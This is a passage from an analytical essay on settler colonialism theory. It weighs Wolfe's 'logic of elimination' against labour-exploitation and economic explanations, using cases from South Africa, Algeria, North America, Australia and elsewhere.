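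From 1959 the apartheid government planned to turn the reserves into separate states. It later declared four of them independent and took South African citizenship away from the people it assigned to those states, many of whom had never lived there. This was elimination in something close to Wolfe's sense, because it was meant to end these people's claim to the rest of the country. Many of them kept working in white-owned mines, factories and kitchens.

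A defender of Wolfe can reply by pointing to how white rule ended. South Africa's economy depended on Black workers, and Black South Africans struck, boycotted and won majority rule in 1994. Englert himself observes that exploited majorities defeated all the settler colonies in Africa, while settlers' descendants still govern Australia and Canada. This is roughly what one would expect if it matters whether settlers need native labour. But population ratios might explain the difference equally well. Whites were never much more than a fifth of South Africa's population, and natives usually heavily outnumbered the settlers who relied most on their labour.

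### French Algeria

Wolfe also left out Algeria, which had about a million settlers by the 1950s, because its settlers lived off native labour. Englert doubts that the French had a settler colony in mind when they invaded in 1830. Resistance drew the army inland, and the authorities then brought in French, Spanish and Italian settlers to hold the country.

The conquest and the hunger that followed killed a large part of Algeria's population. According to Foster, it fell from nearly six million in 1830 to 2.5 million in 1852. Many demographers put the 1830 population at about three million, which would make the fall much smaller. Even so, after a famine in the late 1860s, there were fewer Algerians in 1872 than in 1830.

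French officials also broke up native landholding, much as the Dawes Act later did in the United States. An 1873 law turned land that families and tribes held in common into individual property, which settlers and speculators could buy. Wolfe counted the American use of individual title as a method of elimination. In Algeria, many people who lost land this way worked for wages on settlers' farms and vineyards. The measure did similar damage to native society in both countries, but settlers in Algeria had more use for the labor of the people who lost their land.

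The history of citizenship supports Wolfe better. In 1870 France gave citizenship to most of Algeria's Jews, some 35,000 people. Englert reads this as a way to strengthen the European side. Schayegh reports that settlers were furious, partly from anti-Semitism and partly because they feared that Muslims would be next, though settlers who wanted to absorb the natives should have welcomed it. For decades, a Muslim who wanted full citizenship had to give up Islamic personal law, which few were willing to do, and settlers fought even timid plans to give Muslims more representation. They wanted Algerians to keep working for them but not to be able to outvote them. This fits well with Veracini's description of ordinary colonialism, which keeps natives different and subordinate.

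Schayegh also uses the war of independence to object that scholars who call invasion a structure neglect the events that change it. In August 1955 nationalist fighters attacked settlers in and around the port of Philippeville. At the nearby El-Halia mine, Algerian workers killed 37 Europeans they had known for years, ten of them children. Soldiers and settler militias killed thousands of Algerians in revenge, and moderates on both sides lost influence. The historians Jeffrey Ostler and Nancy Shoemaker prefer to call settler colonialism a process. That word fits Algeria better, because seven more years of war destroyed the settler order there. Wolfe had coined his phrase about invasion as a structure for Australia, where there had been no such break.

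### The settlements that failed

Schayegh counted the 243 articles that *Settler Colonial Studies* published between 2011 and 2021. About 84 per cent concerned Palestine/Israel, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, alone or in combination. Nine were about Algeria alone, five about South Africa alone and four about Latin America. Sixty-two per cent of the articles dealt with the period since about 1990.

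He explains the pattern partly by politics. Indigenous movements in the four English-speaking countries had similar histories and led the international campaign for Indigenous rights from the late 1960s to the 1990s, so they were the ones the field's founders saw. The 84 per cent figure slightly overstates the bias towards places where settlers had already won, because the largest single group of articles, 23 per cent, was on Palestine/Israel, where Foster puts the Israeli and Palestinian populations at about seven million each. In any case, a journal's contents show what its contributors care about and cannot make a theory false.

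His more serious objection is to the school's requirement that settlers end up as an independent majority. This excludes colonies where settlers failed to replace the natives, so the cases that remain all show replacement. Schayegh points out that settlers in Algeria and Portuguese Angola worked, lived and pursued political goals much as Australians and Canadians had before independence. He also imagines natives regaining a majority or taking power in one of the English-speaking settler states. By the school's definition, that country would become less worth studying as a case of settler colonialism.

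Veracini could resolve this difficulty with his own definition, though he has not fully done so. In RevDem's *interrogating the fantasy and impact of displacement* (2022), he defines settler colonialism as colonialism that targets native peoples for replacement rather than subordination. This definition depends on what settlers try to do, so failed attempts ought to count as settler colonialism. The school would then have to give Angola as much weight as New Zealand, and could find out how often attempts at replacement succeed.

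### Killing in the Congo and South West Africa

Schayegh goes further and suggests that exploitation and elimination are overlapping variants of a single treatment of native bodies. He argues that a ruler who works people to death regards them as dispensable, and dispensable people can also be eliminated. His most extreme example is the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned privately from 1885 to 1908. Few Europeans settled there. Leopold's managers used horrific violence to make people work, and hundreds of thousands of Congolese died, perhaps millions. Schayegh adds that some exploitation colonies were deadlier than some settler colonies, which is true and easy for readers of Wolfe to forget.

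But "dispensable" has two meanings here. Leopold's managers could do without any particular villager, because they could force another to gather rubber, but unlike a grazier in Victoria, they could not do without villagers altogether. Each death in the Congo slightly reduced the income that the managers were killing people to get, which gave them a reason to stop that the grazier did not have.

His other main example is German South West Africa, now Namibia, where the Herero rebelled in 1904 after losing land and cattle to settlers and traders. General Lothar von Trotha drove them into the desert and ordered his troops to shoot Herero men on sight. By common estimates, well over half of the Herero died, along with about half of the neighbouring Nama. Schayegh cites this to show that eliminatory killing can happen in an ordinary colony. The example is less clear than the Congo, because Germans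 were settling in South West Africa and wanted its pastures, so Wolfe could have used it to support his own argument.

The German governor, Theodor Leutwein, objected to destroying the Herero because the colony needed them as herdsmen and labourers. After the war the authorities held the survivors in camps and forced them to work, and in 1907 they banned Africans from owning land or cattle without the governor's permission. So the colonists killed most of the Herero and then tried to live off the labour of the rest. This supports Schayegh's view that exploitation and elimination occur together, but Leutwein's objection shows that they can conflict.

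Schayegh has since moved closer to Wolfe. In *Commentary to "Settler Colonialism as a Structure?"*, which responds to the collection that contains Pelgrom's essay on Rome, he answers "Yes, but" to the question of whether settler colonialism is a structure. He grants that the difference between eliminating natives and exploiting them is fundamental in principle, but says actual cases are far more complicated.

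### What settlers wanted and what native people did

In the nineteenth century, New Englanders wrote hundreds of local histories reporting that the Indians had died out. The historian Jean O'Brien read more than six hundred such works from Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island, and found that many Indians were still living in the towns described. The writers no longer counted people of mixed descent or with modern habits as truly Indian. Anyone who relied on these books would wrongly conclude that the settlers had eliminated the natives.

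In *A Structure, Not an Event*, Kauanui (2016) uses O'Brien's work to argue for "enduring indigeneity", meaning that Native peoples have lasted through settler rule, which has had to hold out against them. Kauanui, who is Native Hawaiian, keeps most of Wolfe's theory and notes that he always credited Native scholars with founding the field. She objects to people who quote his best-known phrase and then write only about settlers. She argues that a history of colonisation that leaves out Native people can become another way of eliminating them.

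In "Indigenous Heterogeneity" (2014), the Australian historian Tim Rowse argued that a single logic could not account for how differently Indigenous people had lived under colonial rule. He also complained that Wolfe's followers could fit both the removal of children and a monument to those children into the same logic. Veracini replied that Rowse was contradicting himself by calling the theory both too rigid and able to absorb anything. But the two complaints are compatible, because scholars who reach the same conclusion every time have to be flexible about the evidence.

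The best evidence for native agency is what Indigenous movements achieved after the 1960s. By then Indigenous populations were growing, and more of their members lived in cities, belonged to unions or went to university. The United States gave up its policy of ending tribal recognition. In 1975 New Zealand set up a permanent tribunal to investigate breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs had signed with the Crown in 1840. Also in 1975, Cree and Inuit negotiators won a land agreement in northern Quebec.

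Few of these people could have stopped the economy by refusing to work. Schayegh explains their success partly by the Cold War, when Western governments did not want to look bad on human rights. Two Aboriginal petitions to the United Nations unsettled the Australian government in 1970, while foreign campaigners barely bothered Latin American dictators. Wolfe seems to have underrated what native people could do without economic leverage, at least under a government that cared about its reputation.

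Wolfe accepted that native people acted for themselves, though O'Brien found that he rarely examined how. His followers can add that settlers kept looking for new methods because native people kept defeating the old ones. For example, people whom Victoria expelled from its reserves camped next to them. This is a good answer, but it makes native resistance one of the causes of settler policy, so a historian who leaves it out cannot explain why the policy changed. Donald Denoon conceded in 1995 that his own *Settler Capitalism* had underplayed what Indigenous peoples did.

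### Slaves, indentured workers and the native–settler division

Wolfe counted everyone in a settler colony who was not native as a settler, including slaves. He knew that slaves had come against their will, but he thought their presence was still part of the process that dispossessed the natives. He thought the division between settlers and natives described people's positions in that process, regardless of their wishes.

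Wolfe's division of people into settlers and natives gives some strange results. When the United States removed the Cherokee in 1838, some of the richer families took enslaved black people west with them. Under Wolfe's division, the enslaved people were settlers and their owners were natives. Kelley objected that Wolfe wrote as though indigenous people existed only in the Americas and Australasia. The Africans whom traders shipped across the Atlantic were also indigenous people, and they lost their land entirely.

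Indentured workers, who signed on for a fixed term of years, do not fit either. Millions of them, especially from India and China, went to colonies of both kinds. The South African mines began importing Chinese labourers in 1904 and had sent them home by 1910. Over the next decade, according to a study that Schayegh quotes, the authorities extended many of the restrictions on these labourers to some 263,000 African miners from outside the country. Because the Chinese labourers were neither settlers nor natives, a historian who looked only at those two groups would miss where the restrictions on African miners came from.

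Veracini broke with Wolfe on this point. In an obituary of Wolfe, he compared his own three-part view, of settlers, natives and outsiders, to a waltz, and Wolfe's two-part view to a salsa. Iyko Day, who writes about Asians in North America, also uses three positions, which she calls native, alien and settler.

The best case for Wolfe's rule comes from Hawaii. Planters brought in Japanese and other Asian workers to cut sugar cane, and many of the workers' descendants later prospered and held office. The Native Hawaiian scholar Haunani-Kay Trask called these descendants "settlers of color" because, even though their grandparents had been poor, they now had a stake in a state that stood on land taken from Native Hawaiians.

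Englert defines a settler as someone whose group has a legal right to dispossess others and benefit from it, which handles both Hawaii and the Cherokee slaves. An enslaved woman in Georgia had no such right, while the Algerian Jews of 1870 had just acquired a share in one. People can become settlers under this definition, which seems closer to what happened than giving them a label on arrival. But it has no term for indentured workers, so it needs Veracini's category of outsiders or a similar one.

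### Whether the theory has become a doctrine

Adam Kirsch, an American poet and critic, objected to the theory's influence more than to its account of history. In *On Settler Colonialism* (2024) he argued that academics and activists had turned it into an ideology, in which settlers' descendants inherit their guilt much as Christians inherit original sin. Nobody expects most Americans or Australians to leave, so the guilt has no practical remedy in those countries. Israel is much smaller, and Kirsch thought the doctrine had led some people to excuse the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In an essay the same year, Joel Kotkin added that many settlers were refugees, such as Huguenots escaping persecution in France and Jews escaping the Nazis.

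The legal scholar Alonso Gurmendi (2024), in *Adam Kirsch's colonial revisionism should shame his publishers*, replied that people can call settler colonialism an Australian idea of the 1990s only if they ignore seven decades of writing from the Global South. He is right about the dates, since Fayez Sayegh, for example, used the concept in *Zionist Colonialism in Palestine* in 1965. But the Palestine Liberation Organization published that pamphlet, so the longer history does not show that the idea was ever free of politics. Kotkin's point about refugees is easier to answer, because a family can flee persecution in one country and still take someone's farm in another.

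Kirsch's charge is reasonable against some of the theory's users, including Wolfe. Wolfe wrote that scholars who resist putting elimination first are taking a settler's perspective. That response avoids their arguments and makes no sense as a reply to Speed. The complaint also comes from the left. Jack Davies's Marxist critique, *The World Turned Outside In*, calls one of the field's main claims moral and academic, with no analytical value. But people's misuse of the theory does not change the Australian evidence on whether graziers in Victoria wanted Aboriginal people gone.

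Veracini's *Response to 'Settler Colonialism as a Structure?'* describes the logic of elimination as a lens for scholars to test, and says they can learn from negative results. One essay he discusses contains such a result. In 1675 Pieter van Hoorn, a member of the council that governed the Dutch East Indies, urged the Dutch East India Company to let an independent settler community grow at Batavia, now Jakarta. The company refused because it had a very profitable monopoly and the settlers would have needed the right to trade on their own account.

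## What decided whether colonists took labour or land

The Dutch East India Company turned settlers away from Batavia to protect its profits, and many economists explain colonial policy in general by profit. They argue that colonists used native people or replaced them depending on which was more profitable. Wolfe also started from what colonists wanted, but he thought that once settlers had founded a society on native land, they would go on eliminating native people even as the economy changed. The two views therefore differ most on what settlers do when their incentives change.

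### Free land and unfree workers

Russian peasants were free in 1550, but a century later they were serfs, whom the law tied to a landlord. In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) thought the cause was that Russia had too much land. When anyone can start a farm, a man will work for a landowner only if the wage is at least what he could earn on his own farm. If good land is plentiful, that is about as much as he produces for the landowner, who is left with no profit. Landowners who do not work can then live off their estates only if somebody stops the workers from leaving.

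Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free workers and landowners who do not work, but never all three. Muscovy was fighting long wars and could not pay its soldiers from taxes, so it made them landowners, giving them estates with peasants to work them. After 1552 it conquered the Volga basin, where the soil was better, and peasants left the old estates to farm there. The landowners competed for those who remained, and the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

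The northern United States had free land and free workers, and most farms were family farms. The South had free land and landowners, and the landowners bought slaves. A country can have both landowners and free workers only if land is scarce, either because the population is large or because the government keeps workers off the land. Wakefield's plan to raise the price of colonial land would have kept British migrants off it, and South Africa's 1913 act did the same to Africans.

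Domar credited Wakefield with an early version of the idea. Wakefield's best-known example was Thomas Peel, a wealthy Englishman who took workers and supplies to the new Swan River colony in Western Australia in 1829. In Wakefield's telling, the workers soon left to get their own land, leaving Peel without a servant to make his bed or fetch water from the river. Karl Marx retold the story in *Capital* (1867), joking that Peel had brought everything except the English social relations that made people work for him. Peel also arrived too late to claim the land he had been promised, and many of his people fell ill. But the colony remained short of labour, and from 1850 it took convicts, as Domar's argument would suggest.

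The land at Swan River belonged to the Noongar people. Domar's model includes landowners, workers and a government, but no existing inhabitants. In a colony, land is free for settlers only once someone has taken it from its owners. Family farmers need a lot of land and few workers, so the combination that Domar thought best for ordinary farmers was also the most dangerous for Indigenous people.

Domar admitted that his argument could not predict which two of the three a country would get, because that depended on the government. The fourteenth-century Black Death made land abundant in England, but serfdom did not come back. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* gives the usual explanation, that vacant farms gave peasants somewhere else to go. Scarce labour therefore gives landlords a reason to coerce workers but also gives workers a better chance of escaping. Klein and Ogilvie, in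 *Was Domar Right?*, compared the two effects in 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757 and found that more land per worker led to more coercion on balance. But Bohemian lords already had the power to coerce, so this result does little to explain how lords acquire that power.

### Where natives were many and where they were few

In 1536 a large Spanish expedition founded Buenos Aires, where the surrounding people were few and did not live in permanent villages. The Spaniards could not force enough of them to grow food and began to starve. They moved upriver to Asunción, in what is now Paraguay, and enslaved the larger farming population there. When colonists eventually returned to Argentina, more of them were European settlers, and they used little forced labour.

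*Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) uses this episode to illustrate a general pattern. A dense population gave colonisers workers for mines and plantations, and often a tax system they could take over, while a sparse one left room for settlers. In the paper's sample of about ninety former colonies, Europeans averaged 18.7 per cent of the population in 1900 where population density in 1500 had been below the median, and 4.7 per cent where it had been above.

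They also compared population density in 1500 with a score from 0 to 10 for how safe investments were from government seizure between 1985 and 1995. Across 75 countries, the score was about a quarter of a point lower for each doubling of density, which explained 16 per cent of the variation. They attribute this to colonisers having set up governments either to extract wealth from natives or to protect settlers' property.

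But the score measures the risk to foreign investors in the late twentieth century. Australia and the United States score well, although their governments had taken most of the land from native peoples. Acemoglu and colleagues do note that the original inhabitants of New Zealand and North America did not become rich when those places did, and that many had not survived colonisation.

Domar thought landowners coerced workers where labour was scarce, whereas in the later study colonisers did so where it was plentiful. The two accounts are compatible if Domar was explaining how much each worker was worth and the later study was explaining how many natives colonisers could capture and control. Where land was plentiful but natives were few or could easily move away, planters who wanted unfree workers shipped them in. Domar's argument therefore helps explain why the American South had slaves, but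 not why most of them were African.

### Density was partly the colonists' doing

The people colonists met were often the survivors of a much larger population. An epidemic killed most of the people on the coast of southern New England between 1616 and 1619, and the Pilgrims built Plymouth on the site of a village the epidemic had emptied. Smallpox struck the Aboriginal people around Sydney in 1789, the year after the British arrived. In both places, settlers found the land thinly populated partly because Europeans or their diseases had arrived earlier.

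Measuring density in 1500 keeps most of these deaths out of the explanation, but the figure can be very different from the density colonists later faced. The Caribbean islands were fairly densely populated in 1500, and most of their people died soon after Europeans came. By the paper's rule, colonists there should have used native labour, but they used African slaves instead. The paper suggests either that the Spanish had already set up a system of extraction that later planters developed further, or that the soil and climate suited sugar.

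War and eviction had the same effect more slowly. Graziers in Victoria drove Aboriginal people off their country, which left fewer potential workers for later settlers. In 1860, the relative value of land and labour gave settlers good economic reasons to do without Aboriginal workers, but settlers had created many of those reasons themselves since the 1830s.

### Where Europeans died

Before the British chose New South Wales for their convicts, an official committee considered an island up the Gambia River but rejected it because too many convicts would die there. In the first year of the Sierra Leone Company's colony, 72 per cent of the European settlers died.

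Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), argued that Europeans settled where they could expect to survive, and that elsewhere they were more likely to set up a state to extract wealth. They mainly wanted to know how institutions affect income today. They needed a factor that had influenced institutions without directly affecting modern incomes, because rich countries can also afford better institutions. They chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies, mostly before 1850. Malaria and yellow fever killed many of these Europeans, but far fewer local adults, who often had some immunity.

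"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" used full data for 64 former colonies. People of European descent made up an average of 32 per cent of the population in 1900 in the quarter of colonies with the lowest settler death rates, compared with 0.5 per cent in the quarter with the highest. A doubling of the death rate was associated with a fall of about 0.4 points in the ten-point score for how safe property was from seizure, and death rates alone explained 27 per cent of the variation in that score. The paper estimated that giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise its income as much as sevenfold.

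The death rates are much less reliable than these results suggest. Albouy's (2012) comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* found that only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. The original paper took the other 36 rates from countries it judged to have similar diseases. Angola and Uganda, for example, were both given a rate from French soldiers in western Mali. Mali's own rate was 2,940 deaths per thousand a year, which the paper calculated by multiplying the toll of a two-month yellow fever epidemic by six.

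Albouy also objected that some death rates came from soldiers in barracks and others from soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter. The United States had a barracks rate of 15. The rates for much of Latin America came from bishops and had been scaled up to match French troops campaigning in Mexico. Campaign rates were more common for countries that are now poor and less secure for investors, which made the theory look stronger than it was.

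When he kept only the 28 countries with their own rates, the link between mortality and institutions was almost as strong, but it was no longer statistically significant at the usual level once he controlled for factors such as latitude. When he also controlled for whether a rate came from a campaign or from African labourers, the link weakened by about two-fifths, and he could not rule out that there was no link.

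In *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60 per cent of the sample, although insurers and naval doctors had left evidence about many of those places. They thought he had coded campaigns inconsistently and that his results depended largely on one country, the Gambia. They agreed that some of the highest mortality rates were too high, so they capped all rates at 250 per thousand, which a leading nineteenth-century expert had given as the average for European soldiers in West Africa. This made the estimated effect larger and more precise. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because the cap narrows the range of mortality rates, and Albouy objected that it also removes much of the variation within Africa.

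Some settlers seem to have accepted a high risk of death if the reward was large enough. Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that a death rate of 250 per thousand a year would deter all but the most reckless settlers. Yet by an estimate that Albouy quotes, British settlers in Virginia died at a rate of 283 per thousand a year between 1618 and 1624, and Virginia still became a settler colony. Acemoglu and colleagues had themselves noted that many Europeans went to the deadly Caribbean because incomes there were so high.

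The argument over Mali's death rate matters a great deal for the estimate of Nigeria's income but less for whether colonists took labour or land. Few people doubt that disease kept European farmers out of most of West Africa. But even good mortality data would show only where Europeans could live, not what they would do to the people already there. Europeans survived well in both South Africa and Victoria, but relied on native labour only in South Africa. Population density is more useful for that question, though *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) objects that the 2002 study did not properly measure the number of people per unit of arable land.

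### When states stop sending settlers

In *Settling for Less* (2023), the political scientist Lachlan McNamee asks why states send settlers to some places and not others. He argues that states and settlers often want different things. In 1763, for example, the British Crown forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, mainly to save money on soldiers, but colonists such as George Washington wanted that land. According to Spectre's *How Settler Colonies Fail* (2025), a review of the book, McNamee thinks Wolfe's main error was to treat the state and the settlers as one.

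In his account, a state sponsors settlement mostly when it fears losing a border region to a rival or to rebels. It cannot tell which locals are loyal, so it moves in people of the same ethnicity as its rulers. The cost rises as the country industrialises, because people who can earn good wages in a city want more money to farm on a frontier. Eventually the state gives up or finds another way to hold the region.

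New Guinea provides his best comparison, because two states tried to settle the same island. Indonesia moved 300,000 farmers into the western half between 1984 and 1999, while it was fighting Papuans who wanted independence. Australia was much richer, and few Australians wanted to move to its part of the island, which became independent in 1975. Many of the Papuan politicians who took over would have preferred to join Australia as a province. In Xinjiang, China settled many Han Chinese after it fell out with the Soviet Union, but since the 1980s most potential migrants have preferred China's eastern cities.

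Cooper (2024), a historian of empire, praises these case studies but rejects McNamee's general conclusion that "as states modernize, they lose the power to colonize". European countries had been urbanising since the eighteenth century, so urbanisation cannot explain why they gave up most of their colonies between 1945 and 1965, including those with few settlers. McNamee also largely leaves out the Soviet Union, which modernised while deporting whole peoples and resettling others. He does not discuss Kenya, where the government had to decide whether to keep supporting its existing settlers.

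McNamee's evidence shows that replacement is not automatic. A state can want a region, start to settle it and then stop because it costs too much. But he explains when states send new settlers, while Wolfe mostly wrote about places where settlers were already in charge. Australia gave up Papua New Guinea but did not return Victoria to its Aboriginal owners. Native people are also not necessarily safe once settlers stop coming. Cooper points out that China still represses the people of Xinjiang in other ways.

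### Using people or clearing them: an invented example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how incentives could lead a colonist to switch from using native people for labour to clearing them off the land. It includes only the colonist's income and leaves out everything the native people lose, which in the real cases included their lives.

Suppose 1,000 people live on some land. If a colonist makes them work, each produces 10 a year for him and costs him 4 to coerce, which leaves 6,000. He also earns 2,000 from the land they are not using, for a total of 8,000. If he clears them off, he earns 12,000 from all the land but pays 5,000 to remove them, which leaves 7,000. He therefore keeps them and makes them work.

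Then he finds other workers or a machine, and what each native person produces for him is worth only 5. Their work brings in 1,000 in total after the cost of coercion, and with the 2,000 from the land he earns 3,000. Clearing still brings in 7,000, so he now earns more by removing them. If a new law or armed resistance raises the cost of removal to 10,000, clearing brings in only 2,000, and he keeps them.

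| | Using the people | Clearing the land |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| After their work loses half its value | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| After removal also becomes twice as costly | 3,000 | 2,000 |

The people could be in danger even while their work still had value. At the original cost of removal, the colonist gains more by removing them than by using their labour once each person's work is worth less than 9. If the work keeps its full value but only 500 people live there, using their labour brings in 5,000, and he would remove them even if removing 500 cost as much as removing 1,000. This matches the finding that settlers went where natives were few. It also shows why natives could be in danger even in a colony that was short of labour.

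The last change in the example protected the natives even though their work had lost half its value. Law and resistance can therefore partly replace leverage, but only while they keep removal expensive. The colonist could also stop coercing the natives and leave them on their part of the land, which would bring in 2,000. In the last row, this earns him as much as clearing, and it would be his best choice if their work were worth less than the cost of coercing them.

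### What the calculation leaves out

For Wolfe, the example's biggest omission would be that settlers want to own the country as well as profit from it. The example includes no cost for living alongside people with an older claim to the land, however useful those people are as workers. One could add such a cost, but if it is set at whatever level makes clearing profitable, the calculation no longer explains why settlers chose to clear.

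Settlers have also paid for the society they wanted. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast Queensland, where smallholders grew sugar, with Caribbean slavery. But Queensland's planters had first relied on Pacific Islanders, many of whom recruiters had kidnapped or deceived. In 1901 the new Australian parliament voted to deport most of the Islanders, and the government then paid growers a bounty for sugar produced by white workers. These expensive measures made the workforce whiter, but they also gave white workers jobs, so they fit both Wolfe's account and Englert's account of quarrels among settlers.

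Settlers also worked to make removal easier, whereas the example treats its difficulty as outside their control. They brought in more settlers, who could form militias and elect governments that changed the law. Wolfe's "structure" can be understood partly as the courts, police and land offices that made each later removal easier than the first.

Clearing is also hard to undo. Colonists can use native workers now and still remove them later, but they cannot easily bring back people they have killed or scattered. If the value of native labour rises and falls, a single decade when it is low may be enough for native people to lose their land. Over a century, a series of ordinary calculations about profit could then look very much like a fixed drive to eliminate them.

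Historians can tell the two views apart only in cases where profit and the supposed drive would lead settlers to act differently. Northern Australia is one such case. Its cattle stations needed Aboriginal stockmen, and many station owners let them and their families stay on their own country. Settlers in Victoria had much the same ideas about race but less need for Aboriginal workers, and they left Aboriginal people far less room. This contrast favours the explanation from incentives. Yet officials in the north also removed many children of mixed descent, including from stations where they might have grown up to work.

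Child removal is the best evidence for Wolfe's theory here. It continued in south-eastern Australia into the 1960s, more than a century after settlers had taken most of the land. Officials had to pay for the institutions, and before *Mabo* the children had no legal claim to land for their removal to extinguish. It is hard to see what anyone earned from this. The officials may have been acting on racial beliefs that no longer served an economic purpose, but Wolfe's theory, unlike the economic calculation, at least predicts that such policies will persist.

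Timing is a further test. If incentives decide, colonists should treat native workers worse soon after their labour loses its value, and better where removal becomes expensive. If Wolfe is right, pressure on native workers' land and separate identity should exist even while employers still need them, and should continue when neither land nor labour is at stake.

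## What happened when colonised labour was no longer needed

Near the end of his 2006 article, Wolfe asked what happens to colonised people when the colonisers no longer want their work, using Black Americans as his example. Slave owners rarely killed the people they owned, because each death lost them money. Emancipation ended that protection and left Black people, in Wolfe's words, "surplus to some requirements", which made their position more like that of Indians. He pointed out that lynching and the Jim Crow laws came after slavery, and he saw segregated cities and crowded prisons as later signs of the same change. In his view, once colonised people "outlive their utility", settler societies can turn to the removal and confinement they had already used on natives.

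Lynching is weak evidence that settlers try to eliminate colonised people once they no longer need their labour. It was most common in the 1890s, when southern planters wanted Black workers so badly that several states taxed the agents who recruited them for jobs elsewhere. Wolfe accepted that their value as cheap labour still gave Black people some protection. A better test came between the 1940s and the 1960s, when machines took over cotton picking. Some white southerners wanted their Black neighbours gone, and in 1962 segregationist groups gave about two hundred people one-way bus tickets out of the South. But millions of Black Americans had already moved to cities where they could vote, and in 1965 Congress protected their right to vote in the South too. Many stayed poor, and the prison population rose steeply from the 1970s, but no government tried to expel them.

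Black Americans also had no older claim to the land for whites to extinguish. The histories of peoples who had such a claim, such as Native nations in North America, Aboriginal stockmen, black South Africans and Palestinians, are a better test of whether exploitation turns into elimination.

### Native nations after the fur trade

In the 1750s, France and Britain needed the native nations around the Great Lakes even more as soldiers than as fur traders. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how officials maintained these alliances with gifts of powder, cloth and tools. After Britain conquered Canada in 1760, its commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut the gifts because he no longer had to compete with France for allies. The nations lost influence almost as soon as France left, but they recovered some of it by fighting. In 1763 native forces took eight British forts, and Britain resumed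 the gifts.

American independence gave native nations two rival powers to deal with again, since the British in Canada supplied those resisting the United States. This support ended with the War of 1812. British negotiators first asked for a native buffer state near the Great Lakes, then dropped the demand to get peace. Spain gave up Florida a few years later. No European power would now arm a native nation east of the Mississippi, and in 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act. The historian Claudio Saunt estimates that the United States expelled about 80,000 native people from the East over the next decade. The usual estimate is that 4,000 of about 16,000 Cherokee died.

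The decline of trade also helped settlers get the land. The south-eastern nations had sold deerskins to Europe, but by 1800 deer were scarce and many hunters owed money to traders. President Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1803 that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay. Two years later the Choctaw ceded about four million acres, and nearly all the payment went to a trading firm.

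The timing fits Wolfe's idea, but settler numbers and land values were also rising. Ohio's settler population grew from about 45,000 in 1800 to 581,000 in 1820, and the cotton gin had made Choctaw and Creek land much more valuable to planters. Traders were still making good money from Great Lakes furs in the 1820s, when white politicians were already demanding removal. Settlers wanted the land whether or not anyone needed native hunters, and the main change by 1830 was that nobody powerful would lose much by letting them take it.

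On the Canadian prairies, the loss of economic use is easier to separate from the arrival of settlers. For most of a century the Hudson's Bay Company bought furs and dried bison meat from Cree and Métis hunters, and it generally discouraged farming settlers, who would have harmed the trade. In 1870 it transferred its claim to the region to Canada, which wanted the land for a railway and wheat farms and did not need the hunters. By about 1880 hunters had killed nearly all the bison. In *Clearing the Plains* (2013), James Daschuk describes how officials withheld food from hungry people until they moved to reserves. Few settlers had arrived yet, so pressure from their numbers cannot explain this.

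On Lake Superior, the Ojibwe's usefulness to white residents helped them stay. In 1850 federal officials tried to draw them out of Wisconsin and Michigan by moving their yearly treaty payment to a distant post in Minnesota. The money came late, and about 400 people died at the post or on the winter journey home. White residents who traded with the Ojibwe and hired them opposed the removal, and an 1854 treaty gave most of the bands reservations near their homes. The poor farmland also helped them stay.

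### Aboriginal stockmen after equal wages

Until the 1960s, cattle stations in northern Australia paid Aboriginal stockmen a small fraction of a white stockman's wage, plus rations for them and their families. According to Schayegh, a national council for Aboriginal advancement had persuaded the trade union congress by 1963 to end wage discrimination formally. In March 1966 the commission that set Australian wages ruled that Aboriginal stockmen in the Northern Territory must get the same pay as white ones. It expected some Aboriginal stockmen to lose their jobs, and delayed the change until December 1968 so that owners could prepare.

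In August 1966, about 200 Gurindji led by Vincent Lingiari walked off Wave Hill, a station owned by the British meat company Vestey. They were demanding better pay, and in 1967 they also asked the governor-general for about 1,300 square kilometres of their own country.

Once the new wage applied, many owners dismissed stockmen or stopped feeding the stockmen's relatives, and whole communities moved to reserves or to camps on the edges of towns. The same happened in the Kimberley region of Western Australia, where people from the stations crowded into Fitzroy Crossing and Halls Creek.

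Higher wages were only one cause. Owners were already replacing riders with trucks and fences, and later used helicopters. Beef prices collapsed in 1974. Some families left by choice, because they could now claim government benefits and no longer had to depend on a station manager. How much each cause mattered is hard to say, but higher wages and helicopters both made a stockman worth less to an owner, just as the value of native labour fell in the invented example of the colonist.

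The decade after Aboriginal labour lost its economic use was the best for Aboriginal land in the Northern Territory since the colonists came, so that loss did not lead straight to elimination. In 1975 the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, gave the Gurindji a lease over some 3,200 square kilometres. His conservative successor got the Territory's land rights act through Parliament in 1976, and Aboriginal people now hold freehold title to about half of the Territory. However, the act allowed claims to a pastoral lease only if Aboriginal people had already acquired it. People who had lived on other stations often lost daily access to their country, much as Wolfe would have expected.

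Politics explains the gains better than economics does. In 1965 students toured segregated country towns by bus to publicise conditions there, and in a 1967 referendum more than 90 per cent of voters agreed to let the federal parliament make special laws for Aboriginal people in the states. The Gurindji's supporters in the unions and the cities kept campaigning for land after the stations needed fewer stockmen.

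The outcome depended heavily on who made the law. In Western Australia, stockmen also lost their work, but the state government sided with the mining and oil companies. In 1980 it sent a drilling rig under police escort onto Noonkanbah, a station that an Aboriginal community had held since 1976. In 1985 the state's upper house rejected a land rights bill, and people in the Kimberley had to wait until after *Mabo* for native title.

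### South Africa's removals

A 1967 South African government circular set out an official policy very like Wolfe's idea. Africans could live in white areas only while they worked there, and had to leave for their homelands once they were "no longer fit for work or superfluous in the labour market". *Contextualising Apartheid at the End of Empire* names women, the elderly, the unemployed and people the government considered politically undesirable as particular targets.

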